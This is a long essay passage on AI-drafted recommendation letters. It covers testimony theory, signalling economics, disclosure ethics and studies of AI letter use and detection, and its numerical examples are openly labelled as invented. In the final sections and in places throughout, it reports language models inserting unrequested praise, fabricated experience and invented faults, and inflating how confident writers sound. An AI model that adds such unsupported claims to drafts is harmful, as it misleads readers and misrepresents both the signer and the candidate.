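Weir's signature may also be evidence in its own right. In their draft paper *Why Take Our Word For It?*, Maitra and Nolan (2008) defend what they call the Staking View, on which telling someone something is like placing a bet. If Irene learns that Dean has bet money on rain tomorrow, she has some evidence that it will rain, whether or not she trusts him, because he had a reason to find out before betting. A speaker who tells you something bets her reputation in the same way, and the more she stands to lose, the better the evidence.

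People are warier of anonymous sources because those sources risk less. A friend's word is worth more than a passer-by's because speakers have more reason to protect their reputation with people they will meet again. So professors who send students to the same departments every year risk more than a summer employer who writes once. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that referees who wrote several letters distinguished more sharply between candidates, though these referees also had more candidates to compare.

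Maitra and Nolan think the assurance view faces a dilemma. If Irene knows that Dean is ignorant about trees, his guarantee that a tree is a scribbly gum gives her no knowledge. If she knows he is an expert, he can simply tell her, and the guarantee adds nothing. Maitra and Nolan instead treat his choice to speak as evidence, in addition to whatever she knows about his expertise. One might object that a speaker with a perfect record has little to lose from one mistake. They reply that hearers may remember errors better than successes, so even he has something to lose.

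But a forced or accidental bet is no evidence about the outcome, as Maitra and Nolan say. If Weir signs a letter unread, she is like someone who bets without looking at the name of the horse. She can still lose her money, but her bet is no evidence that the horse will win. The reader can infer only that she was willing to sign something for Tomas, which she might have refused to do for a hopeless student.

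Vague praise also involves little risk, because nobody can show that Tomas lacks "rare intellectual curiosity". The claim about the calibration error is riskier, since a colleague from the laboratory could contradict it. Even being right wouldn't fully protect Weir, because, as Maitra and Nolan note, people can lose their reputation for care if they turn out to have had no good grounds for a true statement. Blaming the software wouldn't help her much either. In Maitra and Nolan's example, Irene sends Dean down a false shortcut and explains that Betsy told her about it, which is a poor excuse unless Irene can add that Betsy's directions have always been good. Weir would need to be able to say that the model had always been reliable about her students.

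The three approaches mostly agree about the four degrees of help, but they locate the damage in different places.

| Degree of help | Inference from the signer's record | Reliable words | Staked reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing the signer's text | Still sound, except where the tool changed an adjective | Reliable if the claims stay as they were | She bets on her own claims |
| Drafting from the signer's notes | Sound for the facts; length and fluency now reveal little | As reliable as the notes and the tool together | She bets on her own claims, if she has read the draft |
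| Supplying facts or judgments the signer did not give | Her record does not cover these claims | Unreliable, even when a claim happens to be true | She bets on claims she cannot judge |
| Producing a text that is signed unread | Supports only her willingness to sign | Depends on what the tool had to work from | She risks her name without choosing the claims |

### What a detailed letter is worth, in numbers

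How much an AI draft costs the reader depends on figures that nobody has, so the ones below are invented. Suppose 30% of applicants are strong. Before AI, a detailed letter comes for 60% of strong applicants and 15% of weak ones. It is four times as probable if the applicant is strong, and this figure of 4 is its likelihood ratio. To apply it, the reader turns 30% into odds of 3 to 7 and multiplies:

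odds after the letter = odds before × likelihood ratio = 3/7 × 4 = 12/7

Odds of 12 to 7 mean 12 chances in 19, or 63%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 applicants, 180 of the 300 strong ones and 105 of the 700 weak ones have detailed letters, so 180 of the 285 applicants with detailed letters, or 63%, are strong.

Now suppose every signer uses AI, and 90% of strong applicants and 75% of weak ones get detailed letters. The ratio drops to 1.2 and the probability to 34%, barely above the reader's starting estimate. Strong applicants get detailed letters more often than before, but so do many weak applicants, so a detailed letter is only slight evidence that an applicant is strong.

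Suppose instead that half the signers use AI and the reader can't tell which half. Assume also that the tool is less discriminating, so that its users produce a detailed letter 90% of the time for strong and weak applicants alike. Detailed letters then come for 75% of strong applicants and 52.5% of weak ones. The ratio is 1.43 and the probability 38%. (If the tool favoured strong applicants as much as in the previous case, the probability would be 42%.)

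So half the signers using AI can do nearly as much damage as all of them using it, because AI users produce detailed letters much more often. Signers who write unaided account for half of all letters but only 24% of the detailed ones. If the reader could identify those detailed letters, each would raise the probability to 63%, while the AI letters would leave it at 30%. A reader who can't tell them apart has to give every detailed letter the weighted average, 38%. A student with a detailed letter written unaided therefore loses 25 percentage points because other professors used AI, and a student with a detailed AI letter gains eight.

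Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, use the same kind of weighting to predict how people should judge a writer who may have used AI, but their experiment suggests that people don't judge this way. They showed 647 Americans emails in imagined situations, and participants who were told nothing about AI judged the senders about as favourably as participants who knew a person had written every word. An admissions reader who did the same would keep treating a detailed letter as worth 63% when it was worth 38%. However, the participants were judging the writer, while an admissions reader is judging the applicant.

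The loss that honest letters suffer has a parallel in reliabilism. Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* examines the idea that a hearer gains knowledge only if she could not easily have met false testimony and believed it. On that standard, she must be good enough at screening out the false testimony around her. When inventions become common and look like the real thing, a reader may no longer be good enough at this, and then even Weir's true letter doesn't give her knowledge, though the letter is unchanged. Fricker ends up doubting that knowledge requires this much, but even if she is right, the probability is still 38%.

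A ranking that Weir chose herself can restore much of the evidence the reader has lost. Suppose 60% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones get a high ranking. A high ranking is then three times as likely for a strong applicant as for a weak one. If the ranking is independent of the letter's detail, the reader can multiply this ratio by the ratio for the detail.

| Who uses AI for the wording | Detailed letter alone | Detailed letter and a high ranking chosen by the signer |
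|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 63% | 84% |
| Half the signers, undetected | 38% | 65% |
| Everyone | 34% | 61% |

AI can therefore make the wording almost worthless while the signer's judgment keeps its value. If everyone uses AI and the tool also chooses the ranking, so the ranking carries no information, the probability falls back to 34%, even though the letter could be word for word the same as one whose ranking the signer chose.

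Independence means that, among strong applicants, those with detailed letters are no more likely than the others to be ranked highly, and likewise among weak applicants. This is probably false of real letters. A professor who likes a student tends both to write at length and to rank the student highly, so multiplying the ratios counts her liking twice. In the extreme case, a ranking adds nothing to a detailed letter written without AI, and the reader should be 63% confident that the applicant is strong, not 84%. Once AI supplies the detail, the ranking adds information again and could still bring the reader's confidence to about 61%. The more the wording and the ranking used to convey the same information, the less the reader loses when AI takes over the wording.

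AI can also create a new overlap. If Weir decides on a ranking only after reading a glowing draft, the ranking may partly repeat the draft, in which case it should count for less than a ratio of 3.

A ratio of 3 is also too high for some fields. In the sample of emergency medicine letters that placed over 95% of applicants in the top third, that ranking could have had a ratio of at most about 1.08 if 30% of the applicants were strong. It would have raised a reader's estimate that an applicant was strong from 30% to less than 32%, so it carried almost no information that AI drafting could remove.

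### What effort in a letter signals

The invented figures assume that strong students used to get detailed letters more often. An economic theory may explain why. Michael Spence, who shared the 2001 Nobel Prize in economics, studied employers who know less about applicants' productivity than the applicants do. Econlib's *Michael Spence* describes his finding that it can make sense for highly productive workers to signal their productivity by getting a formal education. The signal works if less productive workers find education harder, and therefore not worth the trouble. In general, a costly signal is informative because it is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality it indicates. An act that is equally hard and expensive for everyone is not a costly signal in this sense, however hard or expensive it is.

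In Spence's case, the worker makes the effort to signal something about himself or herself. With a reference, Weir makes the effort but the reader wants to know about Tomas, so it is less clear what her effort signals.

A detailed letter may signal that the referee knows the student. Someone who supervised Tomas for six months can recall the calibration error in a minute, while someone who lectured to him among 200 others would have to interview him or make something up. Detail takes less effort for the referee who knows him, as Spence's theory requires. The letter could also signal care. An evening's writing takes Weir about the same effort whichever student it is for, but she is more willing to give up the evening for a student she thinks deserves it. Or the letter may only show that she had the evening free. A semi-retired professor can write three pages about anyone, while a clinician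 with dozens of residency letters to finish may write half a page about the best student she has had.

AI removes most of the differences between letters that come from how much spare time referees have, which helps students whose referees are busy. In the invented figures, 40% of strong students went without a detailed letter before AI, and some of them presumably had good referees who had no time. But AI also makes it easy for referees to write at length about students they barely remember, so detail is no longer good evidence of a referee's knowledge or care.

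In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) define a "mental proof" as an observable act that certifies something hidden in a person's mind, such as what she values or knows. They argue that AI can weaken such proofs by making the acts easy. How much that matters depends on what the reader wants to learn. Zhu and Molnar note that a handwritten apology shows more remorse than a text message partly because it takes longer, and the sacrifice is much of the point of an apology. An admissions reader isn't particularly interested in whether the letter was hard for Weir to write, and would lose nothing if she dictated everything she knew about Tomas in five minutes.

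*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models what happens when AI makes a written signal easier to produce. Applicants are of high or low ability, and both can buy help that the employer can't observe. The help saves weaker applicants more effort, so it narrows the difference in effort that made the signal credible. If standing out is then no longer worth it, strong and weak applicants may submit the same thing, and the employer learns nothing from it.

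The employer may also go on learning just as much, but with more effort on both sides. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a page of application takes a strong applicant two hours and a weak one five, and that being taken for strong is worth four hours' work to either. One page tells them apart, because the weak applicant won't work five hours to gain four. If AI cuts the time per page to half an hour for the strong applicant and one hour for the weak one, the weak applicant would write up to four pages. The strong applicant then has to write more than four, which takes slightly over two hours, and pay for the tool. The employer can still tell them apart, but has four times as much to read. Vaccari similarly finds that AI can leave people worse off even when the signals still fully reveal ability.

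Vaccari's applicants can also show ability through evidence that AI is less able to replace, such as a supervised work trial. This evidence takes strong applicants less effort than weak ones, and the gap is wider than it is for writing, so it can still separate them when written work alone no longer does. Employers who relied on applicants' writing have particular reason to want it, given the loss that Galdin and Silbert studied on a freelancing platform in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

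A ranking in a reference can also be informative, even though it takes no time to write. If Weir writes that Tomas is among the best three of about forty students, she can truthfully say the same of only two others. Using AI doesn't change that limit. But the limit only constrains her if someone would notice her putting ten students in the top three, which a department can do if it keeps her old letters on file.

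## Does undisclosed help break the trust?

An admissions reader who assumes that referees still write their own letters will overrate a detailed letter from a language model. Weir could prevent this by adding a line at the foot of her letter saying how she wrote it. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) observe in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* that few writers volunteer such a line. Whether leaving it out wrongs the reader depends on what a signed letter implies about how it was written.

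By signing the letter, Weir implies that she knows what it says, that she saw what she describes seeing, and that the opinions are hers. She does not claim to have chosen every word. Professors have long dictated letters and reused old ones, and experienced readers know this. Busy people used to mark some of their letters "dictated but not read", presumably because recipients would otherwise have assumed that the sender had read them.

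### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Kant describes a man who packs a suitcase to make his friend believe he is going away, though he has no plans to travel. He deceives his friend by planting false evidence, and he could also lie by announcing that he is leaving town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he could say "Don't worry if you do not find me here tomorrow", which need not be false but is meant to mislead. He arguably takes less responsibility for what he only implies than for what he asserts.

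Weir could do any of these with an AI draft. She lies if she writes that she composed the letter without help. She misleads if she writes that it took several drafts to do Tomas justice, when the model produced them all in a minute. She deceives by an act rather than a statement, as in the suitcase example, if she asks the model to add a few typing errors to make the letter look like her own work. Fang and colleagues cite research on students who similarly change the tone and style of AI text before handing it in.

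Most signers probably do none of this. They sign without mentioning the help, just as Weir doesn't mention her spell-checker or that she wrote the letter on a train. Silence misleads when three conditions all hold: the reader reasonably assumes something about how the text was written, relies on that assumption, and would judge differently if told the truth. A professor who reuses a paragraph without saying so doesn't mislead, because readers can't reasonably assume that professors never do this. They can reasonably assume that Weir typed the letter at her desk, but nobody relies on it. A reader may rely on her having picked the calibration story herself from six months of memories, yet think no less of Tomas on hearing that the model picked it from her notes.

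The last condition needs a limit, because some readers would mark down any letter that involved AI, just as some would mark down a referee with a foreign name. A change of judgment should count only if the undisclosed fact bears on what the reader is using the text for, which for an admissions reader is assessing Tomas.

### A recommendation, a condolence letter and a sworn statement

If a model only polishes Weir's letter, her silence is usually harmless, because readers can no longer reasonably assume that a professor's grammar is unaided, and they don't choose chemists by it. But polishing can also change how sure the writer sounds. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political questions. AI models wrote other versions from the same people's numerical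 ratings, bullet points or finished paragraphs. About 10,000 readers, who did not know AI was involved, then judged both. The AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Across 20 such scales, the models shifted readers' impressions by an average of 10 points when they worked from bullet points, and still by 6 when they only improved a finished paragraph.

The writers could edit the AI versions to reflect their opinions, but did so only 23% of the time. They had less at stake than a referee, and the models date from 2025. Still, if polishing inflates Weir's praise, a note about AI won't help, because the reader won't know which adjective to discount.

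When the model drafts from Weir's notes, whether it does harm not to disclose its help depends on how full the notes were, because the reader may judge how well she knows Tomas by the amount of detail. If she gave the model a page of notes, that inference is sound and not disclosing the help does no harm. But if she gave it three lines and got back two pages, the reader will credit her with knowledge she doesn't have, even if she could defend each sentence.

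When the model supplies the claim that Tomas was a mentor, silence about AI is not the main problem. It would be absurd to add a footnote admitting that software suggested the claim, though Weir could say that it comes from his CV, if it does. If she signs a letter without reading it, she misleads the reader even if every sentence is true, because the reader assumes that she knows what she signed. If she admitted that she hadn't read it, the reader would probably throw it away.

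A colleague's widow who receives a condolence letter from Weir doesn't need an assessment of her husband, but she would like to know that Weir thought about him and took some trouble. *The illusion of empathy* describes authenticity at such moments as an expected demonstration of sincerity and commitment. In Persuasion's *You Can't Trust Anything Anyone Writes*, Talia Barnes gives the example of a supervisor who congratulates a team with an email pasted from a chatbot. The email rings hollow, however well meant, because the supervisor skipped the thinking that writing involves. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites research in which users of AI writing tools found them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for personal ones.

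So a draft from notes, which is harmless in a reference, would mislead the widow. She would probably rather have the notes. A printed verse in a shop-bought card doesn't mislead her, since anyone can see that Weir did not write it.

The injured person wants an apology to admit what the writer did as well as show effort, and a writer can sincerely adopt an admission that someone else worded. A harder case is Srivastava's example of a judge reading a beautifully written letter of remorse, in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations* (2025). Srivastava argues that text may stop being an indicator of human intent and thought. The judge is not the person wronged and wants to know whether the offender is sorry, so the wording itself was the evidence. It was never very good evidence, because an offender awaiting sentence has a strong reason to sound sorry.

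Readers of a sworn statement know that a lawyer may have drafted it, but they expect it to match what the witness remembers and how sure she is. If she says "I think the car was blue" and a model changes this to "the car was blue", she will swear to a certainty she never had, so polishing can do serious harm here. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident (at the 10th percentile), and by 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Hesitant witnesses, whose doubts the court most needs to hear, may therefore be the most affected. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* holds that an accused person has some moral right to have accusers testify under penalty of perjury, but that penalty can make a witness careful only about claims she knows she is making.

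| Text | What the reader chiefly relies on | Help that can go unmentioned without misleading | Help that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The signer's observations and judgment | Polishing that keeps the strength of each claim; drafting from full notes | Padding thin notes; adding facts or praise; signing unread |
| Condolence letter | The sender's time and thought | Correcting spelling and grammar | Drafting in words the sender did not choose |
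| Sworn statement | The witness's memory, and how sure she is | Correcting grammar; putting events in order | Changing what she claims or how firmly she claims it |

Fang and colleagues found less variation between kinds of text than this table suggests. They described imaginary situations to 727 people in the United States, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. Whether the text was meant to evaluate its writer, teach or entertain made no significant difference. But they did not test messages of sympathy or sworn evidence, and their examples included a job applicant's cover letter, which is used to assess its writer. The writer's effort made no significant difference either. People were more likely to want disclosure if the writer couldn't have produced comparable work alone or had used the AI's text almost unchanged. Those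 given the reader's side also wanted it more when the writer had let the AI lead.

### How much to disclose

The best reason for requiring signers to disclose every use of AI is that they are poor judges of when their own use needs disclosing. Signers and readers disagree most about letters in which the AI made most of the decisions. In Fang and colleagues' baseline situation, where the writer let the AI take the lead, writers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. The study's coefficients imply almost no difference if the writer had steered the AI closely and nothing else changed.

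A signer may also fail to notice how much she has handed over. Seberger, Datta Gupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed academic workers during the early uptake of ChatGPT. In *Communicative surrogates and the ethics of LLM-mediated communication*, they argue that such systems take on communicative work without clearly signalling when delegation becomes substitution. Weir might begin by asking for a tidier sentence and end by asking what else people say about students like Tomas, and nothing on the screen would show her that the job had changed. If she always disclosed her use of AI, she wouldn't have to notice when that happened.

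Disclosure also makes writers state what they would otherwise only imply. If Weir has to write "the observations and the ranking are mine", she would have to lie to pass off the mentoring claim as her own, rather than just keep quiet. Disclosure may also help readers. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that people who were unsure who had written a research summary stopped attending to its scientific merit and looked for robotic phrasing.

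A blanket disclosure rule tells readers little, because "AI was used" could mean that AI corrected a comma or invented a mentor. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) says that current policies in academic publishing require authors to report AI use without specifying what they should report or in what form. People may also think a writer who admits to AI help is less competent, according to research that *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites. Careful signers would then risk their reputations by following the rule, while careless ones ignored it. Srivastava suggests a better approach, a statement of what the AI contributed, modelled on declarations of conflicts of interest. The paper ends with one, which lists help with searching the literature, proofreading, refining the text and writing code.

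At the other extreme, several commenters under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* would judge a text by its content and ignore where it came from. One cares much more about how well a text matches the world than about whether a person produced it. Another thinks that if we judge words by the thought process behind them, ad hominem attacks become good reasoning.

This works for anything the reader can check. Another commenter imagines two posts. One gives a number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, and the other collects Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If both turned out to come from a language model, the number would be worth as much as before, but the accounts would be worthless. A reference is much closer to the accounts, apart from a few checkable details such as Tomas's prizes.

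The remaining policy, disclosing whatever affects how far the reader can rely on the letter, seems the best of the three. People already treat human help this way. A referee doesn't mention a colleague who corrected a comma, but should say so when passing on the laboratory manager's opinion. However, Weir must guess what a stranger assumes, and Fang and colleagues' results suggest that she will guess in her own favour. She can correct for this by imagining that the reader telephones to ask how she wrote the letter. If she would be reluctant to answer, she should include the answer in the letter. Usually one sentence would be enough, saying that she drafted it with an AI tool from her own notes and checked every statement.

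### If everyone assumes AI help

Under the reliance test, whether something is deceptive depends on what readers assume, and their assumptions can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that tact already relaxes the norm of truthfulness, presumably by tacit consent, so a host knows how much to believe when a guest praises the soup. If readers come to assume that a model drafted every letter, Weir's silence about the drafting will not deceive them.

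In November 2024 people did not generally assume that AI had written what they were reading. Zhu and Molnar reminded some participants that a chatbot might have written the email they were shown. From those participants' ratings of the sender, the researchers calculated that they put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%, and at 14% for a job applicant's cover letter. Yet 46% of the whole sample had used AI for messages to other people in the previous two weeks. The calculation assumes that people weight their impressions of a sender by how likely they think AI authorship is. Two more years of AI use have presumably raised the figures, and it is probably no longer reasonable for a reader to assume that professors write every sentence unaided. The argument therefore succeeds for polishing and for faithful drafts from full notes.

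Readers who expect a model to have worded the letter can still expect Weir to have read it and to have seen what she describes. They would have reason to give up that expectation only if signers generally stopped reading what they signed. Failing to disclose AI use would then deceive nobody, but readers would learn almost nothing from a signature. Even if only the wording is in doubt, a letter can lose much of its value as evidence without anyone being deceived. In the invented figures, a detailed letter became only slight evidence once every signer used AI.

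Srivastava proposes a measure called authorship entropy for a reader's uncertainty about who or what wrote a text. If the only candidates are a person and a single model, and the model wrote it with probability *p*, the measure in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit, the maximum, at even odds and about 0.7 bits at Zhu and Molnar's 19%. It falls to zero when the reader is sure whether a person or a model wrote the text. So by this measure, universal AI drafting would leave readers as well off as they were before chatbots, although they could no longer learn anything about Weir from her prose. Srivastava's worry about losing the link to intent is sound, but entropy doesn't measure what the words reveal about the signer.

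### Who else can be wronged

Tomas asked for Weir's opinion of him. If she forwarded his email to a model and signed the result, he didn't get it and has no way of knowing. If an interviewer asks about the students the letter says he mentored, he must either contradict his referee or go along with an invention. But the letter may win him a place, so he is unlikely to complain.

The candidates Tomas competes with never see the letter. If the invented mentoring wins him the last place, the person who loses it may be someone who really helped younger students. A committee that knows about AI and discounts all such claims doesn't solve this, because it also discounts the true ones.

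Undisclosed AI help also disadvantages signers who write without it. When Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20p each to divide between themselves and the unseen writer of a paragraph, readers entrusted an average of 1.56p more to writers whose paragraphs came from AI. The difference was 2.49p where the AI had changed readers' impressions most and only 0.58p where it had changed them little. These readers did not know about the AI. If readers begin to suspect it, they may suspect the wrong people. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of marketplace reviews, notes that Amazon buyers can suspect any title because they cannot verify where a book came from. It cites research in which people lost trust in AI-written content specifically when they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing.

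In *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, a paper on social media, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) conclude, roughly, that AI involvement lowers epistemic trust, meaning people's readiness to believe what others tell them. The lower trust is sometimes justified and sometimes unjust to the speaker, but readers often can't tell which. They can trust as before and risk being gullible, or trust everyone less and risk being unjust to some.

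Weir gave a telephone number, so an admissions reader can call to check, which people scrolling through social media usually can't do. But a reader with a few hundred files will call only about the letters that look odd, and some will look odd only because English is not the referee's first language.

### Signers who write in a second language or have a disability

Suppose Ferreira, a chemist in São Paulo, recommends a student as good as Tomas to the same department. Her English is correct but stiff, and before AI that probably hurt her students' chances. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, AI help multiplied by 4.1 the odds that readers would take a writer for a native speaker. Ferreira's reader may also mistake her for one, but her first language has no bearing on how good her student is. A reader who would think less of the student after learning that Ferreira isn't a native speaker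 is using the letter badly, and she owes that reader no disclosure.

Ferreira does need to take care over how strongly she praises the student. A Dutch commenter under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* likes to be direct, finds that foreign readers take this badly, and regards AI help as a kind of translation. That is fair, and translation can include the register. When a referee who praises sparingly writes "good", the right translation may be "excellent" in a country where referees routinely use that word. But choosing between the two means judging the student, and Ferreira is less able than Weir to hear the difference in English. She could ask the tool to explain in Portuguese how strong each phrase will sound, then decide for herself.

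Some signers need help from AI because of a disability. People who do not speak may use speech devices, a form of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC). AssistiveWare's *Let's look before we leap* (2025) points out that AAC users already meet people who assume their words come from someone else, and errors by AI make this worse. If only those who used AI had to declare it, a referee with such a device would face more disbelief and might have to reveal a disability to explain the declaration.

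AAC users disagree about how much help to accept. *I, Robot?* (2025) cites research in which some would give up some authorship for speed when time was short, while others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves. In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, the writer chose AI help because conversations move on before an AAC user can finish a sentence, but still takes seriously the question of whose words they are. Speed matters less for a reference because nobody is waiting for it mid-conversation, though typing one may still be exhausting.

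Help with the wording need not make a statement less the signer's own. *Making my voice and owning its future* describes how Preece, Sullivan and colleagues wrote together. Preece, the first author, uses AAC and does not read. The group combined sentences Preece had composed earlier with things Preece said in their discussions and edited them into passages of about a hundred words. They then read these together and rewrote them until Preece was satisfied. Preece adopted that text more thoroughly than many professors adopt a letter they have typed themselves. The helpers were people, but a referee could go through an AI draft aloud in the same way.

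A fair rule would therefore have every signer state what they supplied and checked, whatever software they used. Weir, Ferreira and a referee who uses AAC could all truthfully say that the observations and ranking are theirs and that they checked every claim, but a professor who signed a letter without reading it could not.

Replacing letters with telephone calls would be less fair. Srivastava notes that employers who distrust written applications are turning to live tests and interviews, which can be hard on introverts, non-native speakers and people who do better in writing. A call to the referee would be hard on Ferreira in the same way, and harder on someone who speaks through a device. The department could email its questions instead, but it might then wonder whether the referee had written the answers.

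## Studies of AI-written recommendation letters

The worked example of detailed letters used invented figures for how many signers use AI and how often AI drafts overpraise weak candidates. Researchers have begun to measure both. Their studies are mostly small, many come from American medical schools, and several tested models that are years out of date.

### How many letters involve AI

The commonly quoted figure that about 30% of teachers have used AI to help with recommendation letters comes from foundry10, an American education research organisation. According to GradPilot, a college admissions blog, foundry10 surveyed 425 American high-school teachers and 523 teenagers in February and March 2024, and published the results that July as *Navigating College Applications with AI*. Education Week (2024) reports that 130 of the teachers had used AI to help with recommendation letters and 267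 had not. About half of the users wanted to make the task less stressful, and about a third thought AI improved their letters. Of those who had not used it, about half feared that their letters would lack a personal touch, and just over 40% worried about passing off AI's work as their own.

"Help" in this survey could mean anything from correcting a comma to writing the whole letter. The figure is also old, and Riddhi Divanji, a co-author of the study, said in EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025) that it had most likely risen. Teachers rated AI help with letters as more ethical than students did (3.26 versus 2.91 on a five-point scale), so Tomas may be less comfortable with Weir's methods than she is.

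The medical faculty who spoke to the AAMC all described careful habits. Michael Kozak, an instructional designer at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, said he would not just take what the tool "spits out". But a professor who signs letters unread is unlikely to tell a reporter about it, so these interviews can't show how common careful use is.

Mangold and Ream (2024) knew of no study that had counted AI-written letters to professional schools. Hawthorne, Tamburini and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications*, have since run 660 letters through a commercial detector. The letters supported applicants whom the University of Connecticut had invited to interview. The detector flagged 13 of 231 letters (5.6%) from the 2022–23 season, 9 of 179 (5.0%) from 2023–24, and 44 of 250 (17.6%) from 2024–25.

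Some of those flags must be false alarms. An earlier test had found that the detector recognised 95% of human-written documents as human, which means it would flag about 5% of letters even if nobody used AI. That is roughly what it flagged in the first two seasons. If 5.6% of human-written letters set it off, and it catches every AI-written one, then the true share *x* in 2024–25 satisfies

x + 0.056 (1 − x) = 0.176

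which gives 12.7%, or about one letter in eight. The real share could be higher, because a detector may miss drafts that signers have edited.

The same detector did much worse on the applicants' personal statements. It flagged 43 of 66 (65.2%) from 2022–23. Residency programmes start reading applications in September, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November, so most of those flags were presumably false. By 2024–25 the flagged share had fallen to 43.5%. Hawthorne and colleagues suggest that applicants had grown warier of AI, but the fall is hard to interpret when so many of the early flags were probably false. The letters give a more believable baseline, though they come from one programme and were tested with only one detector.

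Researchers can correct for a detector's false alarms when they estimate AI use across a whole pool of texts, but a committee can't make that correction when it judges a single letter. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis, estimates AI use across large collections of text because detection of individual texts is unreliable and may be biased. Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026) also studied a whole pool in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*. They found significantly more AI use in 2023–24 than in 2021–22 and advise schools not to run detectors on individual applications.

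### Whether readers can tell

The main test of human readers is *Brain versus bot* (2023), by Preiksaitis, Nash and colleagues, which dates from when ChatGPT was about a year old. They asked 32 academic physicians, all experienced readers of such letters, to judge letters supporting promotion to associate professor. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT-created letters of recommendation are nearly indistinguishable from human-authored letters* (2023), the team invented four candidates and gave each a detailed profile with education, jobs and awards but no gender. Two experienced colleagues wrote letters as they usually would. Two junior colleagues who had never written such a letter prompted ChatGPT with the candidates' achievements. The team then formatted all the letters alike.

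The physicians identified the author correctly 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who felt more certain or took longer were no more accurate. The physicians rated letters as better written and more persuasive when they believed a person had written them.

In the experiment, novices using a 2023 chatbot could produce letters that passed for those of experienced referees. But the candidates were fictional, so the experienced writers had never met them either and had no real incident, such as a calibration error, to recall. Such details might make a real referee's letter easier to recognise, and a current model's letters might be harder to recognise as AI-written than ChatGPT's were then. No comparable test of letters from a current model seems to have been published.

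An accuracy of 59.4% is little use to a committee. If readers were equally accurate on AI-written and human-written letters, and AI wrote 127 letters out of 1,000, as in the estimate above, readers would correctly suspect 75 of those. They would also wrongly suspect 354 of the other 873, so more than four out of five suspicions would be false.

Some readers still intend to act on their suspicions. In *Digital Signature* (Morgan, 2025), a newsletter article for orthopaedic surgeons, the department chair Jonathan Braman warns referees who let AI write the letter that he will "hold it against you and, unfortunately, probably against the student." Unless he is much better at spotting AI than those 32 physicians, many of the students he marks down will have referees who wrote every word themselves. Morgan imagines that referees may one day show how strongly they recommend a student by saying that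 they wrote the letter themselves.

It isn't clear why the physicians preferred letters they thought were written by humans. They may have marked a letter down because they suspected AI, or suspected AI because the letter was dull. *Death of the Personal Statement* (2025), a later study of medical school personal statements, favours the second explanation. Readers in that study tended to assume that the better essays were written by humans, although the AI essays scored higher on average (5.02 against 4.67).

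### Software trained on letters

Software can detect AI-written letters far better than people can, at least under the conditions it was trained for. In *GPT vs. Llama2*, a 2024 conference paper, Martinez, Weiss and colleagues started with 3,841 letters that Fordham University had received for two master's programmes before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write new letters from details in the same applications and revise the original letters. They then trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, on 80% of the letters and tested them on the rest. The best classifiers were right more than 99% of the time, whether the model had written the letter or only revised it. A simpler one, based on word frequencies, was right 86% of the time on letters that GPT-3.5 had revised.

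The test letters came from the same two models as the training letters, so these scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on letters from any other model. The classifiers also failed on other kinds of text. No signer had edited the drafts used in the tests, whereas Weir would edit a draft.

Even a perfect classifier would detect only whether AI was used, which the admissions reader hardly needs to know. The classifiers caught letters that AI had simply been told to revise nearly as well as letters it had written from scratch. A flag on Tomas's letter would therefore give the reader no more information than a bare note that AI was used.

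AI letters were easy to spot partly because they resembled one another. The human letters contained 36,105 different words, compared with 4,909 in the letters GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch and 3,804 in Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 used "unwavering" 1,878 times, while it appeared 16 times in the human letters. "Homework" appeared 319 times in the human letters and once in each model's letters. Some of this sameness comes from the researchers' templated prompts. A referee who supplied a page of notes would get a more distinctive draft.

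But revision also made the letters more alike, even though each revision started from a different human-written letter. The vocabulary fell to 18,477 words with GPT-3.5 and 15,630 with Llama 2. The originals used "exceptional" 321 times, or about once in twelve letters. Llama 2 used it 8,061 times across two revisions of each letter, or slightly more than once per revision on average. Readers can learn nothing from the word once most letters contain it.

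Revision by GPT-3.5 also cut the uses of "months" from 276 to 1 and of "weeks" from 129 to 1. The researchers' processing of the text may be partly responsible for such large drops. Still, Weir should check that her six months and three weeks are in the revised letter.

### Invented particulars

Llama 2 tended to fabricate the same work experience for different candidates. One of its sample letters also has a section on areas for improvement, which says the candidate sometimes managed his time badly and finished projects late. An invented fault could lose a candidate a place, and the candidate would probably never see the letter, yet most worries about AI letters concern unearned praise.

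In more recent drafts, the added claims are less conspicuous. Coursera's *ChatGPT Letter of Recommendation*, a guide for referees, prints prompts next to the letters they produced. One prompt describes a former employee who "managed two junior writers", and the letter adds that he gave them constructive feedback and mentorship that raised the quality of the team's work. Another prompt describes a student's performance in a literature class, and the letter adds that she listens carefully to others and builds on their ideas. Both letters recommend the candidate "without reservation", though neither prompt contained that judgment.

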